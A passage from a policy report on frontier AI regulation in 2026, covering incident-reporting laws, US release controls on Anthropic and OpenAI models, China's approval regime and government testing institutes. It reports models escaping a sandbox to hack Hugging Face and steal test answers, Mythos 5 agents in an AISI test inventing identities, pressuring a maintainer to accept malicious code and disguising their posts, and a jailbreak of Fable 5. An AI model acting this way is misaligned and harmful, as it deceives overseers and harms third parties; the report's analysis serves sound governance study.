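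| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
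| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | No fixed deadline for incidents |
| Japan, AI promotion law | Nobody | – | – |

After a company's first report of an incident, the EU's Code requires updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days that includes the root cause (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Commission has also published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

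The Hugging Face break-in is a good test case for these rules because it was serious but killed nobody. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reconstruct what happened. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattack requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its own part on 21 July.

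AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious incident under the Code. OpenAI's first report would have been due by 26 July even if it had learned of its models' role only on 21 July. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may fall outside it. They also say that OpenAI informed the AI Office. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. These accounts could both be accurate if OpenAI told the AI Office after it told the public.

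California's SB 53 would have required the same report by 5 August, if it required one at all. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably didn't. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception takes place outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

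The models got around OpenAI's controls, but it's unclear whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet, since the damage was small and nobody was hurt. A regulator would need a detailed report to judge whether these conditions were met, but the company has to file one only if they were. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed security, even when no one is harmed.

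New York uses the same definition, so the doubt would remain there after January. On the same assumptions, the deadline there would be 24 July. If the models fell under South Korea's law, OpenAI would have had to respond through its own risk-management system, and the ministry could have investigated. Japan's government could have asked questions and offered advice.

### Cost, paperwork and too few officials

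Companies' objections have shaped these laws. According to CSIS, New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept SB 1047's "kill switch" provision, which required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The remaining duties largely match what the leading companies already do, so compliance should add little to what those companies spend on developing a frontier model. Smaller firms can comply with the EU's Code in simplified ways.

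The complaint about duplicate reporting is more persuasive. A company may have to describe one incident to regulators in the EU, California and New York on three timetables while its engineers are still trying to contain the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies file a brief initial report and provide the details after they have resolved the incident.

The other common criticism is that companies can comply with these laws without becoming safer. Each developer writes its own framework, chooses its risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. There is some evidence of minimal compliance. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, that leading commercial developers had described their training data only in broad terms, while Hugging Face had published detailed descriptions.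 OpenAI had a published safety framework before the July break-in, yet Huxiu reports that OpenAI staff noticed unusual communications by a model during testing in May and let the training continue.

Defenders of the laws can reply that officials can enforce a published promise. Before SB 53, a developer that quietly abandoned its safety framework usually broke no AI law. Now California can penalise the developer, and safety employees who report it have legal protection. The EU can go further by testing the model and comparing the results with the company's report. Such testing is the best answer to the criticism, but it requires enough staff.

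The EU has few staff to enforce these duties. The size Stan (2026) gives for the AI Office's evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* works out at roughly one person for each company that received the August requests. Pisonero Hernández reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chairs who drafted the Code had called for a safety unit of 100 in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

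The Commission is expanding the AI Office and can hire outside experts for individual evaluations. It has also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers, who may save officials months of searching. These measures help most when the AI Office already knows where to look. Checking every major release would take a much larger permanent staff. In late November, civil-society groups were still pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

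## Government control over the release of models

The duties in the EU, California and South Korea do not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A government that wants to control releases can require approval in advance, as aviation authorities do for new types of aircraft. It can also ask a company to wait or to start with a few chosen customers, relying on the company's wish to stay on good terms. Or it can order a model off the market once people are using it. In June 2026 the United States forced two Anthropic models offline and, two weeks later, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models. China requires advance approval for many services open to the public, but officials mainly check the content of the services' answers.

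### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the Al Habtoor Research Centre described as "extraordinarily good at finding software vulnerabilities". Such a model could help a hospital find and fix holes in its systems, or help a criminal break in. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small group of partners, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak. Both companies chose their own partners, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

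The announcement led the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, to draft an executive order. President Trump refused to sign the first version on 21 May, saying "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). That version gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

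The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out a process for developers that choose to take part:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
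2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

The order puts the security agencies in charge. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the process, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, whose AI institute CAISI already tested models. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that might escape its developer's control, would not be "covered" on those grounds alone.

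The 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, though news reports often described the period as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model or define who qualifies as a partner. The government and a developer could agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

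Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and another clause states that it gives no one a right they could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money and leaves the resources for the testing unclear. CISA was poorly placed to help because the administration had cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center.

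### How an export control took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June requiring it to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could lawfully have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality on short notice, so it disabled both for everyone.

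American export law can do this because an "export" need not cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to France (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department can also impose a control on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without first publishing a rule for the whole industry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. Breaking an export control can be a crime, so a company that can't separate its foreign users from its American ones has little choice but to withdraw the model from everyone.

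Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable blocked for Americans too and knew how Anthropic would have to comply. It cites an Axios report in which an unnamed official said the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. This is decent evidence that officials wanted to do more than keep Fable from foreigners, though it comes from one anonymous source.

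The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had used a prompt to get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could complete the same exploit task, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, removing Fable kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it.

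The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

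Anthropic announced several commitments at the same time. It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and set aside computing power for them. It also proposed a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). The scale would measure:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
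- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find it

A jailbreak would score low on the first measure if it revealed only what a weaker public model would also reveal. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak was of this kind. In June, the company and the government had no agreed scale for scoring jailbreaks.

### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

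Mayer Brown's lawyers identify two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

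The lawyers found that the department had used them in several new ways. Its earlier rules had covered model weights, but never a model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Fable users send questions to Anthropic's computers and receive answers, but never the model. The regulation also concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreigner, regardless of country or occupation.

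An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the department could have relied on the model's outputs instead, since users do receive those. But the letter named the models, not any output. The government could also have added models of this kind to its public list of controlled items, so that every developer would have known which models were controlled.

Opinions differ on how a court would rule. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that legislators think it lacks that power now. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that it went beyond the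 statute. Such suits are hard to win because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies. The court may also have nothing left to decide now that the controls have been lifted.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, saying it did so at the government's request. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 27 June, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what another Axios report called "the green light for a broad launch". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

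By mid-July the government was also deciding which companies could use the newest models early, according to two people who spoke to CNBC. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve releases. On 21 July, Google announced that it had given the government access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before launch.

The order had set a deadline of 1 August for the detailed framework. Officials finished it on time, as one told Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. On 4 August they went through it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. By their account:

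- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
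- The government prefers to receive a model that is close to its final form.

Reviewers learn more from testing a nearly finished model, because an early version's score may not apply to the version people will use. But by then the company may have been using early versions internally for months, so the review would come too late to address any risks from that use.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, so that developers can't train for them, but it doesn't explain why the definitions and the procedure are secret too. Smaller developers complained that they can't tell whether their next model will be covered, while their larger competitors have been briefed (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping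 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The same month, the administration announced that developers must report security incidents. The June order does not require this, so the government would need another legal basis to punish a company that failed to report one.

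### Is this licensing?

In an ordinary licensing system, a company cannot legally release a product without approval, knows roughly what it has to show, and can challenge a refusal. The administration maintains that it has no such system, and it can cite section 3(c) and the absence of any penalty for staying out. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also said on social media that it was not conducting AI model oversight. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, presents the order as a standard version of companies' existing practice of giving trusted defenders early access to a model.

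Critics across the political spectrum think the voluntary label is misleading. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, and that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens everyone else. From the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement "de facto involuntary" and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to pass. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government can now shut off an American model whenever someone reports a flaw.

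The timing supports the critics. If the official quoted by Axios was right, Anthropic refused a request to pause and lost its main product for 18 days, and OpenAI then accepted a similar request. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had already limited its cybersecurity model to Daybreak partners. But Anthropic's experience is the only precedent for a company deciding whether to refuse the next request.

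Cooperating with the government does not reliably protect a developer either. Anthropic worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards, but still received the letter three days after release. A licence normally gives its holder some protection if the government suddenly changes its mind, but developers who take part in the American process bear the burden of a review without getting that protection.

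As the administration says, no statute requires government approval to release a model. But the critics are right about the effect, because a developer would be rash to release a frontier model over the government's objection.

The secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the government chooses the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic in February, when the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the export controls, but their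 denial is hard to check without a published standard.

### What Congress could authorise

A formal licensing system would almost certainly need a new statute. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block one created by executive order alone. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches the same conclusion based on the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political importance.

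Free speech law also complicates government control over releases. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software, which in practice meant a licence to publish it. A district court agreed that the software was speech, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, which only machines read. They also think an approval system with proper procedural safeguards could survive even if models are protected. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends including those safeguards whether or not weights count as speech.

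Several bills and drafts cover parts of government control over model releases. The Congressional Research Service mentions H.R. 6356, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address government control over models. The center would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also wants Congress to define this power.

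Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the June dispute might suggest. Most of these critics accept that some models may be too dangerous to release, but object to an unexplained letter sent on a Friday evening.

Even with a statute, normal agency procedure may be too slow for AI, as Mark and Scher warn. If an agency needs a year to write a rule and developers release a new model every few months, the rule will describe models that are already out of date. Congress would have to let officials update the tests quickly while keeping the standard for blocking a release stable enough for a court to apply.

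### China's approval process

China's Interim Measures of 2023 regulate AI services offered to the public. A company that offers a chatbot must keep it from producing content that the law forbids, such as calls to overthrow the state, and must uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion, which include almost any general chatbot, must also complete a security assessment and filing.

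"Filing" works in practice as an approval. The company tests its model and submits the results, with information about its training data and safeguards, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there review the material and can test the model themselves before passing the case to the national office. Hundreds of services have now completed the process, and the regulator publishes lists of them. A company that builds an app on a listed model goes through a simpler registration.

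A technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024 shows roughly what the test involves. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, privacy violations and copyright infringement. It draws a sample of 1,000, and at least 900 of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse. To stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything, the document limits refusals to 5% on a separate set of questions that are harmless but touch on sensitive topics such as Chinese history and politics. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

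Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. In many cases they must display a visible notice, and the file must carry a hidden marker that software can detect.

In 2026 China extended its rules to agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and to human-like services such as AI companions. The December 2025 draft on human-like services would have required providers to remind users after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. A service would also have needed a security assessment once it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds depend on popularity, so an extremely capable model with few users could fall below them.

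The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says China's registration process turned into a licensing regime that lets the government veto what AI products may say. It warns that White House vetting could develop the same way, because a government that can block a company's revenue can also make other demands. The comparison is fair about this leverage, but Chinese officials openly test for political content, and nothing publicly known about the American tests concerns it.

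### Frontier risks in Chinese rules

China addresses loss of control, biological weapons and autonomous hacking mostly in voluntary documents. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it doesn't require developers to test for any particular dangerous capability. The question bank described above mainly tests what a chatbot says, so a model could get a perfect score and still be able to carry out a cyberattack.

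China's voluntary documents go much further than its binding rules. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025 with the regulator's backing, lists loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments that include red-teaming. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It resembles the safety frameworks that American developers publish, but California now penalises developers that don't follow theirs.

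Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work on *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other companies. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance and a way to shut the system down. They surveyed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

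Their report suggests that experts at several of China's leading companies and institutes regard such tests as reasonable, though it does not represent the government's position. Their support would make a binding rule easier to introduce, and China has turned voluntary standards into requirements before. For now, a Chinese developer that skipped a test for hacking ability would at most be breaking a voluntary commitment.

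### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What officials review | Hacking ability of closed frontier models | Content and data safety of public services |
| Legal force | Voluntary review, with binding export controls in reserve | Binding |
| Published criteria | None | Yes, with pass marks, though some content rules are vague |
| Time limit | 30 days for the review; none for the partner stage or an export control | None in the 2023 measures for the security review |
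| Appeal | No right under the order; export controls are hard to challenge in court | Administrative review or a lawsuit, in principle |
| Open-weight models | Excluded | Covered when offered as a public service |

Chinese developers can run the published tests themselves and get a fair idea of whether they will pass, while American developers can't because the NSA's benchmark is classified. Chinese officials still have discretion despite the pass marks, because someone has to judge whether an answer harms the "national image". Companies also have good reason not to challenge a decision in court, since they depend on the same regulator for their next product.

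Neither country's time limit gives a developer a firm release date. In the United States, the order allows the government to ask for a longer partner stage after its 30 days end. The Brennan Center points out that if the government and the developer still disagree when the review ends, the developer can apparently release the model but risks retaliation. In China, a company can't launch until the review is complete, however long that takes.

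Both systems have gaps in their coverage of open-weight models. The American framework excludes these models and places no restrictions on them after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering a change. A voluntary framework would do little about Chinese models. The policy consultant Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because their developers don't need Washington's goodwill.

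China's measures place no clear duty on a company that only publishes a model's weights. A Chinese developer could therefore file its chatbot with regulators, pass the content tests and put the same model's weights online without any official having checked whether the model can hack.

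## Testing by government institutes with the developer's consent

Government testing of frontier models before release mostly depends on the developer's consent. Neither the UK's AISI nor the US's CAISI can order a company to hand over a model. Companies that agree get free testing by specialists, some with access to classified intelligence, and earn goodwill with a government that might otherwise regulate them.

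### From the agreement to the published result

The institute and the developer usually start with a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intent that neither can enforce in court. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

In the simplest form of access, testers use an account to send requests to the unreleased model, which runs on the developer's computers. The developer can also switch off its filters so that testers see what the model can do unfiltered. Anthropic has gone further. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that no customer could use, and internal security information. The researchers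 also saw early safeguards and data about the classifiers. Such access makes it much easier to find a way around a safeguard while the company can still change it.

The developer chooses the release date, so it also decides how long the testers have. At a July hearing of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, committee member Charlie Maynard complained that AISI had only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was short (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said AISI had also been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both could be right, since testers can run a full set of tests on the version they receive and the developer can then change the safeguards.

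After the tests, the institute reports its findings to the developer and suggests fixes, and the developer decides what to do. Only some results become public, either in the developer's system card, the document it publishes with a new model, or through AISI's own publications. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their models, as Google had with Gemini 3. The government replied that it does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

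### The British institute

AISI is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the department that housed it and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. British law has no general system for approving AI models before release. When a peer pointed this out in February, Narayan replied that most regulators check compliance after release, while AISI assesses models beforehand, according to the uncorrected transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan said "We cannot stop those models" in July, when Maynard asked whether the UK could prevent a model's release.

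AISI can still warn the rest of the government. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that the institute shares what it learns with the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, so they can protect critical infrastructure before a model comes out.

AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, nearly three times the headcount of the EU's evaluation unit, and that some of them held senior jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government started it with £100 million. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

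It is unclear exactly how many models AISI has tested. Ministers told Parliament "over 30" in October 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and gave the same figure in April 2026. AISI had tested several more by then, so the later figure is probably out of date. The models include closed ones that AISI sees before release and open-weight ones, which it can test without anyone's permission but only after the weights are public. It recently found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

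AISI had been testing models for two years before it published an overview of its findings. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the overview's subjects as cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee has complained to AISI's new director, Henry de Zoete, that a request to meet the institute went unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

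### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published the results. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's post, describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

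The second was a cyber range, AISI's simulation of a company's network, called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 connected steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

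Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or 220 steps in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6 averaged overall. Mythos Preview usually got stuck at about the same point as Opus 4.6, but when it got past that point it could complete every step.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. With 3 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result is 26% to 88%, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two versions on this range. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of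 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, to compare an old range with a new one. It let the models use the internet, because a human attacker could, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

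In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

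AISI's staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, as nobody was watching the evaluation itself. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went outside their permitted scope in runs with correct instructions.

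The episode supports the case for voluntary testing, because AISI would not have seen a model deceive strangers unprompted without access to Mythos 5 with its filters off. It is also evidence that testers can cause the harm they are looking for. AISI admitted that it had been slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for allowing that access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. In October it published a further independent report, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

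### CAISI and the other institutes

The American institute, CAISI, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to American reviews before release, according to Stan. CAISI's agreements are voluntary too, but it has more leverage than AISI because these companies are American and the American government can restrict their models through export controls, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June. But under the June executive order, the NSA leads the review of hacking ability.

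CAISI also tests Chinese models, without an agreement with their developers. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Anyone can download the DeepSeek weights and repeat the tests, which matters because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad.

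The OECD credits AISI with serving as the model for institutes in several other countries, but most are much smaller or work differently:

- Canada's institute began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and much of its work consists of funding outside researchers.
- Japan's dates from February 2024 and has concentrated on guidance, such as how to plan a red-teaming exercise.
- Singapore's is based at a university. It led the part of a joint test of AI agents that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information.
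- France set up INESIA in January 2025 to coordinate existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and a national testing laboratory, without creating a new legal entity.
- Germany had no separate institute when the international network formed in 2024. Its federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, works on the security of AI systems.

In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that the UK was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Consistent with this, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI released it on 3 September. The agency waited five months for Mythos, including more than three months after Anthropic had agreed in principle to provide access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

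### The dispute over British access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved partners only. The company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, notes that the release was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office would say only that the institute continued to work closely with industry, including Anthropic.

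The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, reported that British officials feared that more American AI companies would turn protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) traces the report to two unnamed people, one a senior administration official. The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes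 the official giving another reason, "because they're American companies", and claiming that the US had followed the same policy with each new frontier model. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

If that was the policy, it did not always keep AISI from getting access to models before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was among a handful of organisations with pre-release access to both Mythos and Fable. Both statements could be true if American officials tested the models first and left the British enough time to do the same.

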